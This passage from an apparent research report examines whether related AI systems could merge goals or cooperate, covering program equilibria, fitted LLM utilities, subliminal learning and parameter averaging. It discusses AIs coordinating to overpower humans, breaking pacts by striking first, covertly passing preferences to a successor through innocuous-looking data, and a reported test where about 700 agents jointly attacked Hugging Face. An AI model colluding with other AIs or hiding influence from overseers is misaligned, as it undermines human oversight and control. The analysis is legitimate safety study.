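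The order in which players give up options can still matter. In another of Conitzer's examples, two players would normally end up with payoffs of 0 and −4, although another available outcome would give them 4 and 1. They can reach it if the second player gives up one of its options and the first player then gives up one of its own. If the first player goes first, the second prefers to keep its option and use it, which leaves the first with −10. Working out whether a safe sequence exists is computationally hard in general.

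### When nobody else is left to check

A large group of AIs could create a program to supervise each new member. *Trustworthy Computing* proposes a simple one called the Monitor. The paper discusses the same kind of pact as the post about stopping a cheat, and assumes about 20 members of similar ability. Every member, including the new one, can read the Monitor's code before it starts running. The Monitor doesn't need to be very intelligent, because it only grants or withholds access keys according to fixed rules. Other programs do need to be highly capable, and they can temporarily borrow enough resources from the group to match any single member.

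With two parties, there is no such pool. A monitor that relies on B's resources to restrain A can't restrain B, and a monitor with enough resources of its own to restrain either side is already much of the way to being the successor. Building the successor jointly avoids the need for a monitor only while both sides can see everything that happens where it is being built.

Sealed hardware offers a partial substitute. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which the auditor AVERI tested Google's Gemini model on questions kept secret from Google, without needing to see the model itself. Both parties approved the code before the encrypted questions and the model entered a protected section of Google's hardware. A 2025 thesis, *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems*, develops related methods based on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim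 is true without revealing the data behind it.

Such methods could help two systems confirm that a machine is running the program they approved. The methods don't show that the program will pursue the right goal, and the systems would still have to trust the hardware.

### Would the successor do what they want?

Even after a perfect handover, the successor might not pursue the agreed goal in situations its builders never tested. The AIs would then face the same alignment problem with the successor that human developers face with them. They might be much better at solving it, but they would also be inspecting a more powerful system.

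Mathematical logic sets one limit on what the systems could verify. An AI might insist on proof that its successor will act well. If the successor acts on whatever it can prove to be good, the AI must trust those proofs before seeing them. By Löb's theorem, a consistent proof system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An AI that accepted only proof could therefore fully approve a successor with a weaker proof system, but not one that reasoned as powerfully as itself. In *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with a researcher in game theory and AI safety, Filan (2026) recalls that people called this the "Löbian obstacle". An AI that settled for strong evidence instead of proof wouldn't face the obstacle in this form, but it would have to accept some risk.

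Each builder also has a reason to secretly add something to the design. *Constructability*, a forum post about AI made of readable code, mentions the Underhanded C Contest as a warning about auditing code written by an intelligent author whom the auditor doesn't trust. Such an author can often hide malicious behaviour. Watching every component go into a machine gives a party little protection if it doesn't fully understand the components. If the parties differ in ability, the weaker one bears more of this risk.

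The closer two systems' goals are, the more reliable a joint successor must be to be worth building, because the systems would get more of what they want without one. Suppose two linear systems can either divide everything equally, which is worth (1 + *s*)/2 to each, or build a successor that would make a perfect hybrid good, worth 1 to each. If the successor fails, both get nothing. Building it is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below (1 − *s*)/2, which is 50% for systems with nothing in common (*s* = 0), 5% at *s* = 0.9 and 0.5% at *s* = 0.99.

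Human control could also block the merger at the design stage. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that an AI that lets humans shut down both it and its successors seemingly can't merge with one that doesn't, or that does so in a different way. Two sibling systems that worked for different companies might have almost the same goals but be unable to agree on whose orders their successor should obey.

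### Changing the goal instead of the machine

Instead of building a successor, each system could rewrite its own goal, as Dai suggested for minds that can't merge. The resources stay where they are, so no transfer can fail. But each system must then inspect the other, which is the difficult task that jointly building a successor was meant to avoid.

A system that has truly adopted the merged goal no longer has a reason to break the agreement. But the system that changes first is at risk until the other does too. If A adopts the merged goal and B keeps its old one, B's goal has the full support of B's resources and some support from A's. The systems could reduce this risk by changing the weights in small steps, just as they could transfer resources in instalments.

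Dai later conjectured that systems able to verify each other's source code can reach exactly the same agreements as systems able to merge. He expected them to adopt a common decision procedure, and one can regard several machines running the same procedure as a single machine in several places. On this view, the systems might not need to merge if each could make its behaviour depend on the other's code.

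### Programs that read each other

Game theorists study program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other programs' source code before choosing a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. In a merger, each system might submit a program that hands over the system's resources only if the other system's program will do the same.

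The simplest solution, which dates from the 1980s, is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players submit it in Conitzer's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each gets 2. If only one does, it defects and the other player gets at most 1. But one extra space in the code would make two such programs defect against each other. Exact copies could use this method easily, while systems trained separately would first have to agree on the program's exact text.

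*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents a sturdier method, in which each program looks for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate. The simplest kind of program cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. When two such programs meet, each seems to need the other's proof first. Löb's theorem, which is also the source of the obstacle to trusting a successor, resolves this circularity. It states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

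Let P be the claim that both programs cooperate. If P is provable, both searches will find a proof that the other side cooperates, so both programs will cooperate and P will be true. This reasoning follows from the code of the two programs, so the proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

Whether the programs cooperate depends on what they try to prove. Oesterheld points out to Filan that "cooperate" and "defect" are just labels in this argument, so if each program defected whenever it could prove that the other would defect, the same logic would make both defect. He also notes that Critch extended the result to programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion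 in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since checked this kind of cooperation with Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs. A program that cooperates only when it can prove that the other will cooperate can't be tricked into cooperating with a defector, as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

Programs can simulate each other instead of relying on proofs. If each simulates the other before choosing, they may run forever. In Oesterheld's solution, with a small probability ε, each program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies its choice. With ε at 5%, a chain of simulations ends after 20 programs on average, and two such programs always cooperate. A player who always defects against one gets 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1 on average, instead of the 2 they would get by cooperating.

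The parties still have to choose which deal to make. Program equilibria can support any outcome that is at least as good for each player as what it would get if the others punished it. In Conitzer's game, one player might always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60% of the time, for average payoffs of 1.2 and 2.4. Some of these outcomes require the programs to randomise together. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, proves that programs relying on simulation can't achieve the full range of outcomes unless they share a source of randomness. A merged system avoids this problem because it can make the random choice for both sides.

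### From proofs to language models

Large neural networks are a poor fit for this theory. Oesterheld asks what programs anyone can prove things about, and he and Filan treat the proofs partly as a metaphor for having good beliefs about another system. In the forum debates, some writers suggest that an opaque system could act through a simple representative whose code others can read. That might work for a narrow promise, such as releasing resources when a condition is met, but it wouldn't reveal what the opaque system plans to do with anything it still controls.

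*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) instead uses language models as approximate interpreters of the other side's program. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well models can read such programs. The models had to predict whether each of 239 strategies would cooperate in all ten rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Models generally did worse on programs that made random choices. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but even a small error rate is worrying if a single mistake could make a system lose everything.

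Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs for repeated games. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and others to deceive when it helped. After each round, the agents could read their opponent's previous program and rewrite their own. The deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. This is mildly encouraging, but a cheated agent in these games could respond in the next round, while a system that has handed everything to a successor would be unable to respond.

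In practice, systems might see only part of each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a set of probabilities over the opponents it might be facing. The model reduces to an ordinary program game if these probabilities identify the opponent exactly, and to the original prisoner's dilemma if they contain no information about it. In experiments with this model, greater transparency increased how much cooperation an equilibrium could sustain. It also increased cooperation in simulated populations where the more successful programs spread.

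Duclaux and colleagues mention that an agent may know little more about another than that both belong to the same family of models. From this, it can infer a little about how the other works without inspecting it. How much it can infer depends on how far further training has changed the systems since they split, and a sibling with a hidden plan to cheat may look the same as one without such a plan.

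### How tempting is it to break the deal?

Suppose two linear systems have merged with equal influence and found no hybrid good, so honouring the agreement is worth (1 + *s*)/2 to each. One of them can try to seize everything. It succeeds with probability *q*. If it fails, the other side takes all, which is still worth *s* to the system that cheated. The attempt also costs it *c* in damage and wasted resources. Cheating is therefore worth *q* + (1 − *q*)*s* − *c*. Subtracting the value of honouring the deal leaves

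(*q* − 1/2)(1 − *s*) − *c*

so cheating pays whenever (*q* − 1/2)(1 − *s*) is greater than *c*.

| Similarity *s* | Gain from cheating at *q* = 0.8, before costs | Chance of success above which cheating pays if *c* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 52% |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.003 | Never pays |

Similar goals leave each system with less to gain or lose by cheating, but they deter cheating only if fighting would do real damage. If a system could take over without damaging anything, any chance of success above one half would make the attempt worthwhile, however close the goals were. A good hybrid also helps, because it makes the agreement more valuable. At *s* = 0.9, a hybrid worth 0.975 to each side reduces the gain from cheating at *q* = 0.8 from 0.03 to 0.005.

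Conitzer gives an example in which small temptations lead to a large loss. Two agents each provide part of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. Both care mainly about the overall quality, which equals the lower of the two choices, but each also gets a small bonus for being the lower one. If both choose 100, each gets 111. An agent that drops to 90 gets 112, so the other has a reason to drop to 80, and so on. The only stable result is for both to choose 0, which gives each 11. Making the goals more similar doesn't prevent this. With steps of one and bonuses a tenth as large, an agent gains only 0.1 from each undercut, but both agents still fall from 101.1 to 1.1.

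Fear can also lead a system to break an agreement that it would prefer to keep. Suppose whichever side strikes first wins with probability 0.8, the odds are even if both strike together, and any fight lowers each side's payoff by 0.05. At *s* = 0.9, a system loses 0.02 by striking a sibling that would have kept the agreement, and gains 0.03 by striking at the same time as a sibling that was about to attack. It should therefore strike if it thinks the sibling is more than 40% likely to do so. At *s* = 0.99, that threshold rises to 94%. But the higher threshold protects the siblings only if they know how similar they are. If they wrongly believe their goals are far apart, they have as much reason to strike first as they would if that were true.

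## Do related neural networks have similar goals, and can those goals be merged?

The calculations so far have started from two utility functions that somebody could write down, but a neural network doesn't contain one. Any goals it has are spread somewhere among the billions of numbers that training adjusts. (Researchers usually call these numbers weights. Here they are parameters, to keep them apart from the weights on the parties' goals.)

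When a commenter on Dai's 2019 essay raised this problem, Dai replied that two AIs wouldn't need to write out their utility functions. Each could isolate the part of its network that does the evaluating, and they could then optimise a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. He thought they would probably also have to look inside those parts to settle the weights. If some AIs' evaluating parts were too entangled with the rest of their networks, he expected AIs with separable goals to outcompete them, because the separable ones could merge.

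This only works if the system has a part that evaluates and that part's output steers what the system does. Most of the evidence on both points comes from asking language models to make choices.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and usually repeated each question ten times to estimate the probability of each choice.

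They then looked for numbers that would explain the choices. In their model, the utility of an outcome is not fixed but varies around an average μ with variance σ², following a bell curve. The probability that a language model picks *x* over *y* is then

Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets. With invented numbers, if the kayak averages 1, a parrot averages 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the kayak 69% of the time. To test the fit, the researchers predicted comparisons they had left out. The predictions improved steadily with the size of the language model, and cycles (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) fell below 1% in the largest ones.

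But merging goals takes more than a ranking, because in a weighted sum the gap between two utilities has to reflect which gambles the system would accept. The gaps fitted here reflect how reliably the model picks one outcome over another, which could be different. Mazeika and colleagues partly address this by including lotteries among the options. As models became more capable, their rating of a lottery came closer to the average rating of its prizes.

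They also looked for the ratings inside the networks. A simple formula applied to a network's internal activity could predict the fitted utilities, and in larger models it did almost as well as the fit to the choices. This is the nearest thing so far to the part that Dai wanted to isolate. But finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it to choose, and the formula alone wouldn't let anyone cut this part out and give it to a successor.

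When the outcomes were amounts of something, such as lives saved, utility often grew with the logarithm of the amount. If those answers reflected real goals, the models would value each additional unit less than the one before, and the frontier between two of them would bulge outward, which would favor a merger.

### Which preferences belong to the network?

The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version barely changed when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options or buried the question in a long software task. But they changed a great deal when the researchers prompted the models to imitate a particular person. The utilities of a simulated Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those of a simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but 0.13 with those of a simulated Donald Trump. So two copies of a network can rank the same outcomes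 very differently if their developers give them different instructions. The network may have values of its own that differ from those of the people it imitates, in which case a merger would have to identify them.

Other researchers have found language models' preferences to be less stable than *Utility Engineering* did. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews recent work and reports that choices can vary with the order of the options, the method of asking, the persona and how the task is presented. Some of this variation may be harmless. *Utility Engineering* argues that a model that answers "A" with the options in either order is expressing indifference, and reports that treating such answers as ties improved the paper's predictions.

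Other inconsistencies are harder to explain away. If a model has a single ranking with random noise, and it prefers A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, it should prefer A to C at least 70% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this on seven models with freely available parameters. Asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred hitting the old woman to hitting the athlete. Violations like this were too large and too frequent to be noise around one ranking, even when the wording and the order of the options were fixed.

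Their alternative is that a model switches between several rankings, each consistent by itself. On the car dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B behaved as if it had about five rankings, and Gemma 4 31B as if it had only one. When judging jokes, though, Gemma 4 behaved as if it had about three. Chawla and colleagues compare a language model to a parliament. If they are right, each model entering a merger already combines several rankings, with weights that nobody negotiated, and two models that disagree overall may still share a ranking.

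However, I wouldn't read all of these rankings as values. It took nearly five of them to explain one small model's answers about which American city had more people, which is a factual question.

These results don't contradict the good fits elsewhere, since one ranking can predict most choices while the rest still follow a pattern. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then tested whether the models would work for outcomes they preferred. Each model wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a competition. The prompt said that if the text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low.

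Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the high-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because texts written under a plain instruction to make an effort won 76.8% of their comparisons. Promised consequences did sometimes affect the work. When success would have funded something harmful, the models' texts won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for no cause.

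This is a serious problem for Dai's proposal. Suppose two systems isolated the parts that answer questions about preferences and built a successor to maximise the average. If those parts never steered the original systems, the successor would pursue something neither system had been pursuing. Mazeika and colleagues provide some evidence against this concern. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-rated option more than 60% of the time. But the models were still choosing between outcomes, not trying to bring one about.

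A system might also enter a merger on behalf of a person. It would then need that person's utility function, and its estimates of that function may be inconsistent too. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked language models how much a described person would pay for various items. The difference between two of these prices should equal the payment that would make the person willing to swap one item for the other. The researchers concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers.

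### Does a shared parent keep preferences close?

Mazeika and colleagues also compared the fitted utilities of every pair of models. The more capable the two models were, the more alike their utilities tended to be, even across different model families. The researchers suspect this is because developers start from much the same training text. But they sorted the models by capability, not by descent, so we can't tell from the comparison how much more alike two models are when they share a parent. The comparison also covers only outcomes that the researchers thought of, and as the three-option example showed, models that agree on ordinary outcomes can still disagree greatly about extreme ones.

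Further training can move a model's preferences away from those of its parent. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly in which six imaginary citizens voted on each question, then trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B to match the votes. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This resembles the proposal that each system should rewrite its own goal to match an agreed compromise, except that the compromise gave no weight to the model's old preferences and nobody asked for its consent. It might not have consented, given that larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed.

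Training on a narrow task can have much wider effects. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code became misaligned in areas well beyond programming. Two siblings that differ only in one specialised round of training may therefore differ in many other ways. A penalty for moving too far from the original model can keep such changes narrow, so how the siblings were trained matters as well as what they learned.

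### Preferences hidden in numbers

The clearest evidence that a shared starting point matters comes from subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from data unrelated to those traits. A team led by Alex Cloud and Minh Le of the AI company Anthropic described it in 2025, and *Nature* published the study in April 2026. EFE's news agency report, *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*, gives the main numbers.

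The team gave GPT-4.1 a liking for owls, had this "teacher" produce lists of numbers, and trained another copy of GPT-4.1, the "student", on the numbers alone. Asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The effect appeared across ten animals and trees. Students of misaligned teachers also encouraged crime and violence, even after the team had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student came from the same model.

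One proposed explanation is that a network's outputs are entangled, so that anything that makes "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers slightly more likely. A student with the same parameters as its teacher has the same links, so learning to produce those numbers also makes it favour owls. A network with a different history would have different links, and training on the same numbers would change it in a different way. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) supports the idea that the student acquires something specific from the teacher. The researchers biased the teacher by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, and part of that pattern reappeared in the student at the same depth in the network.

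Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that uses less compute because it trains a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters. The add-on's rank limits how many kinds of change it can make. They found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained every parameter. It also depended on the background instructions. One student, trained to continue number sequences from a teacher with a preference for wolves, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same instructions as the training, but in only 12.9% when the researchers removed them.

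Feng and colleagues dispute the first of these findings. When they adjusted the learning rate separately for each rank, the effect grew steadily as the rank fell. With about 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student named the cat 3% of the time when they trained all its parameters and 87% of the time when they trained only the smallest possible add-on. More data also strengthened the effect, as did penalties that kept a larger add-on close to its starting point. On this evidence, subliminal learning is strongest when training can't move the student far, and it isn't peculiar to LoRA. Siblings that have had only light further training are in roughly this situation. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between models with different parents.

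The trait can survive for several generations. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of the model Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy on numbers the first one generated. They repeated this for ten generations, each time training a fresh copy on the previous copy's numbers. Across three such chains, the first teachers mentioned owls in all their answers. The share fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, while the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The researchers chose two of the chains because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers, so an average chain might preserve the trait less well.

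When Vo and colleagues removed the usual background instructions, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls altogether, but their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the owl direction. Adding one of these differences to the original model made it talk about owls, even without the instructions.

Having a favourite animal is very different from having a goal, and Cloud's team called the traits they studied simplistic. Still, the results suggest both a benefit and a risk for two sibling models considering a merger. Their shared parameters give them common internal representations, which should make it easier for each to study the other. But shared parameters also give each a way to influence a successor without leaving visible traces. If both contributed training data to a successor built from their common parent, either could pass on its own preferences through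 data that might look like nothing but numbers. The successor's behaviour might not reveal the problem either, as in the case of the silent owls.

### Averaging two networks

The closest technical counterpart to a merger doesn't look for goals at all. It takes two networks that researchers have trained on different rewards and averages their parameters, number by number. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, tried this with LLaMA-7b, a language model that is tiny by today's standards. They trained one copy to write complete news summaries and another to write factually accurate ones, using separate automatic scores as rewards. If θ1 and θ2 are the two sets of parameters, the combined network has the parameters

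λ × θ1 + (1 − λ) × θ2

where λ is any number from 0 to 1. Changing λ takes no further training.

Rame and colleagues tested two hypotheses that closely match questions about mergers. The first is that the combined network scores at least as well on each reward as the average of the two specialist networks' scores, weighted in the same proportions as the networks. A lottery between the specialists with those odds would give the same average score, so the hypothesis is that averaging the networks is at least as good as a lottery. It held in their summarisation tests, where the combined networks' results formed a curve above the straight line between the specialists' results.

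The second hypothesis is that the combined networks lie on the Pareto frontier. Nobody knows the true frontier for such a task, so the researchers compared them with networks trained from the outset on a weighted sum of the two rewards. This sum is the merged utility function from earlier sections, with rewards in place of goals. They measured the area between each method's curve and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. On news articles, averaging scored 0.367 and training on the weighted sum scored 0.340, so averaging was about 8% worse. On Reddit posts, averaging was slightly better, at 1.176 against 1.186. Averaging also needed only two training runs, while the other method needs a new run for each weighting of the rewards.

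An example made up for this report shows why averaging two networks can come close to the best compromise between their rewards without reaching it. Suppose each network has only two parameters, *x* and *y*. The first reward is −4*x*² − *y*², which is highest at (0, 0), and the second is −(*x* − 1)² − 4(*y* − 1)², which is highest at (1, 1).

| Method | Parameters | Score on each reward |
|---|---|---|
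| Fair lottery between the specialists | (0, 0) or (1, 1) | −2.5 on average |
| Averaging the parameters | (0.5, 0.5) | −1.25 |
| Training on the sum of the rewards | (0.2, 0.8) | −0.8 |

Averaging achieves about three-quarters of the possible gain over the lottery. It misses the rest because it treats both parameters alike, although the first reward depends mostly on *x* and the second mostly on *y*. If the specialists were a tenth as far apart, every loss in the table would be a hundred times smaller. Rame and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified case with rounded peaks like these. They consider this case a reasonable approximation when the two networks' parameters stay close.

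A shared starting point keeps related networks close. Networks trained separately from scratch can do the same thing with their parts in a different order, and averaging them then produces a network that no longer does it. For example, a tiny network can compute the size of a number *z*, ignoring its sign, by adding the outputs of two units. The first unit multiplies *z* by 1 and the second multiplies it by −1, and each outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A second network might have the multipliers in the opposite order, −1 and 1. Both networks give 5 for an input of −5. But averaging them makes both multipliers 0, so the combined network gives 0 for every input.

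Researchers have tried to match up the parts of separately trained networks before averaging them, but Rame and colleagues describe the results as moderate. Common lineage therefore makes averaging possible, whereas in merging utility functions it only reduces how much each system gives up. Long or very different further training could still move two related networks too far apart to average.

### Why averaging isn't a merger of goals

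Blending the behaviour of reward-trained networks is not a negotiated merger of goals. In *Rewarded soups*, the rewards are scores that other programs gave to finished text. Training on a score makes high-scoring text more likely, but this doesn't show that the network wants a high score, or wants anything. The two networks also don't bargain. A user picks the blending weight λ by trying several values on sample tasks, and neither network has a disagreement point or any way to refuse.

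The tests also cover only the tasks that the rewards measure. Two systems with real goals might write equally good summaries but pursue completely different goals once they had the power to achieve them. Averaging their parameters might produce a goal in between, one of the two originals, or a goal unlike either. A more relevant experiment would fit utilities to two siblings and to their average, then check whether the average's choices match a weighted sum of the siblings' utilities. Even a good match would not answer Zhou and Ackerman's question of whether those utilities motivate anything.

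Related systems may not need to merge their goals to act together. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the evaluation organisation METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined a single attack on the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test that July. This shows that related agents can coordinate in large numbers without anyone's permission, but these agents were all taking the same test and were not bargaining over different goals.

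## Would closely related AI systems merge, or cooperate without merging?

Dai expects AI systems to merge mainly because those that can will outcompete those that can't. AI developers, or competition between the AIs themselves, will eventually try out far more kinds of mind than biological evolution did. Some of those minds will coordinate much better than humans do, and developers will look for them because coordination is such an advantage. Dai admits that the most successful systems might have given up some of this ability for something more useful, but he sees no specific reason to expect that. (Except where the text names a source, the calculations in this section are this report's own.)

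Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably act as one, even if someone tries to play them off against each other. Carlsmith traces this idea to gains from trade, which agents should be able to capture if they can make binding promises. He adds that a forecast about real AI systems needs separate evidence.

The closest thing to evidence in the discussion of Dai's 2019 essay was a set of historical comparisons. A tiger that attacks one hunter-gatherer probably doesn't expect the whole band to fight back. Hunter-gatherers who raid a farming village may later face an army that thousands of farmers have paid for. European states fought each other constantly, yet divided up much of the world more or less peacefully. Someone replied that each group coordinated well against outsiders without achieving peace among its own members.

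The comparisons are better evidence for coordination than for merger, since none of these groups combined their members' goals. Another commenter pointed out that Cortés and Pizarro conquered empires while the conquistadors were fighting each other. If the conquistadors are a guide, AIs could overpower humans with little coordination.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett also doubts that cooperation always wins. In evolution, an organism does even better if it benefits from others' cooperation without cooperating itself, which helps explain why aggression evolved. Dai replied that he means cooperation with some mechanism to make it mutual. Dai's forecast therefore depends on such mechanisms requiring few resources, and nobody knows whether that will be true for opaque neural networks.

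### Identical goals, poor coordination

The economist Robin Hanson objected that even agents with perfectly matching values can coordinate badly. Dai found this puzzling because he blamed most coordination failures on conflicting interests, such as the shirking and empire-building that get worse as companies grow. Barnett sided with Hanson, arguing that agents also have to know that their values match and that the others are willing to cooperate, and to understand what they would gain.

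A forum post, *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems*, supports Hanson with cases in which people can't find each other. For example, doily makers know that customers exist, but not who they are. According to the post, humans evolved to coordinate in relatively small groups that regularly talked face to face, and these problems have become more common as cheap communication has connected strangers.

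AI systems with identical goals could still fail to coordinate. Suppose 1,000 copies of a system want the same 1,000 jobs done, all equally valuable, and each copy picks a job at random. About 368 jobs will have no copy working on them. A list that assigns each copy a different job would solve the problem. Merging the copies' utility functions would not help, because they are already the same.

Another participant in these debates imagined companies running billions of digital copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, and asked what would happen if the copies decided they should be in charge. The reply was that cooperating isn't trivial even with a near-copy of yourself, and that most copies would probably end up working for the humans who had created them or worked with them most closely.

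Barnett expects AIs to get better at coordinating only gradually. Power would then concentrate gradually too, and people could notice the harm and pull back before it went too far. He thinks humans will probably hand over control of the world when AIs coordinate only modestly better than people do, so humans don't need to solve the problem of a flawless AI coalition. A critic replied that gradual improvement can still end with AIs acting as a single agent. Barnett's argument is also somewhat weaker for closely related AIs, because an update that helps one model coordinate could reach all its copies at once.

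### Why agents might keep some power back

Richard Ngo, who left OpenAI to do independent research, accepts that two agents who decide separately will sometimes work against each other. A married couple could avoid this if one spouse made every decision and gave full weight to the other's wishes. But the other spouse would be foolish to agree, because a spouse with all the power would no longer have a reason to consider anyone else. Ngo therefore thinks each agent will keep some power and accept some waste, as countries do when they choose democracy.

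Dai gives an example of what happens to a party without such protection. Suppose country A would win a war against B with probability 0.9, and the war would cost each country $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead. But if nobody can enforce the result, A can still attack after losing the roll, so B ends up conquered with probability 0.99.

Ngo proposes coalitional agency as an alternative to a merged maximiser. In his view, an agent consists of smaller agents that both cooperate and compete, and each of those may consist of even smaller ones. When agents combine, they should bargain over a decision-making procedure, because they can't foresee every decision they will face. The procedure should give each member a reason to follow it honestly.

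His simplest example is the rule for sharing a cake in which one person cuts and the other chooses. With the two mines from the first section, the paperclip system would divide the ore into two lots and the thumbtack system would pick one. If the paperclip system knows nothing about what the thumbtack system wants, it can put 70 tonnes of northern ore in one lot and everything else in the other, because it could make 700 boxes of paperclips from either. The thumbtack system then takes the larger lot and makes 1,120 boxes of thumbtacks. If the paperclip system does know what the thumbtack system wants, it can offer a lot with just over 70 tonnes of southern ore, which the thumbtack system will accept, and make about 1,120 boxes itself. A merger would give each side 1,000 boxes. Cutting and choosing guarantees each side only 700, but neither has to trust the other's claims.

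For more complicated agents, Ngo suggests prediction markets to settle what the group believes, auctions to decide whose plan it carries out, and votes to settle what it values. One option is a random ballot, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. He hopes that rational agents bargaining over procedures would arrive at something like this arrangement, but he describes the work as vague and tentative. One commenter warned that a member might mislead the others by bidding more than a plan is worth to it. Another doubted that one theory could cover every scale, because the parts of a body live or die together, unlike the members of a community.

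### A mathematical model of agents made of agents

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) develop part of this idea mathematically. They represent an agent as a probability distribution that gives the highest probabilities to the outcomes the agent favours. They define the agent's utility for an outcome as the logarithm of that probability, because language models learn by maximising the log-probability of their training text.

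To combine agents with distributions P1 and P2, they use a logarithmic pool. It gives each outcome a probability proportional to

P1^*w* × P2^(1 − *w*)

and taking logarithms turns this product into the familiar weighted sum of utilities. A member gains if its expected utility is higher under the pool than under its own distribution.

In the example below, which isn't from the paper, two agents share a favourite outcome but have different second choices. The pool uses equal weights, and the last column averages the probabilities.

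| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B | Logarithmic pool | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared favourite | 90% | 90% | 93.75% | 90% |
| A's second choice | 9% | 1% | 3.125% | 5% |
| B's second choice | 1% | 9% | 3.125% | 5% |
| Each agent's expected utility | −0.358 | −0.358 | −0.318 | −0.445 |

Both agents gain from the logarithmic pool because it concentrates on what they agree about. Lee and colleagues prove that every member of a group of any size can gain this way if there are at least three possible outcomes. This is impossible with only two. For example, if both agents prefer the same outcome, the pool lies between their distributions, so the agent with the stronger preference loses. Averaging the distributions can't benefit any member without harming another, however many outcomes there are, because it amounts to picking a dictator at random.

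For some groups, no choice of weights makes every member better off. Even when an agent gains from joining a group, a smaller agent within that agent may lose. If language models contain several rankings, as Chawla and colleagues suggest, a merger could benefit a model overall but leave it worse off according to one of those rankings.

Lee and colleagues also conclude that slight variations on a single agent can't all strictly gain. To a first approximation, their weighted gains and losses cancel out, so if one gains, another loses. This seems slightly too strong as a general rule. If A and B each give 91% to the shared favourite, 5% to their own second choice and 4% to the other's second choice, both still gain, but only by about 0.0004. Their tastes differ about a tenth as much as in the table, on the logarithmic scale, and the gain is about a hundredth as large, which is also how the greenhouse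 losses shrank.

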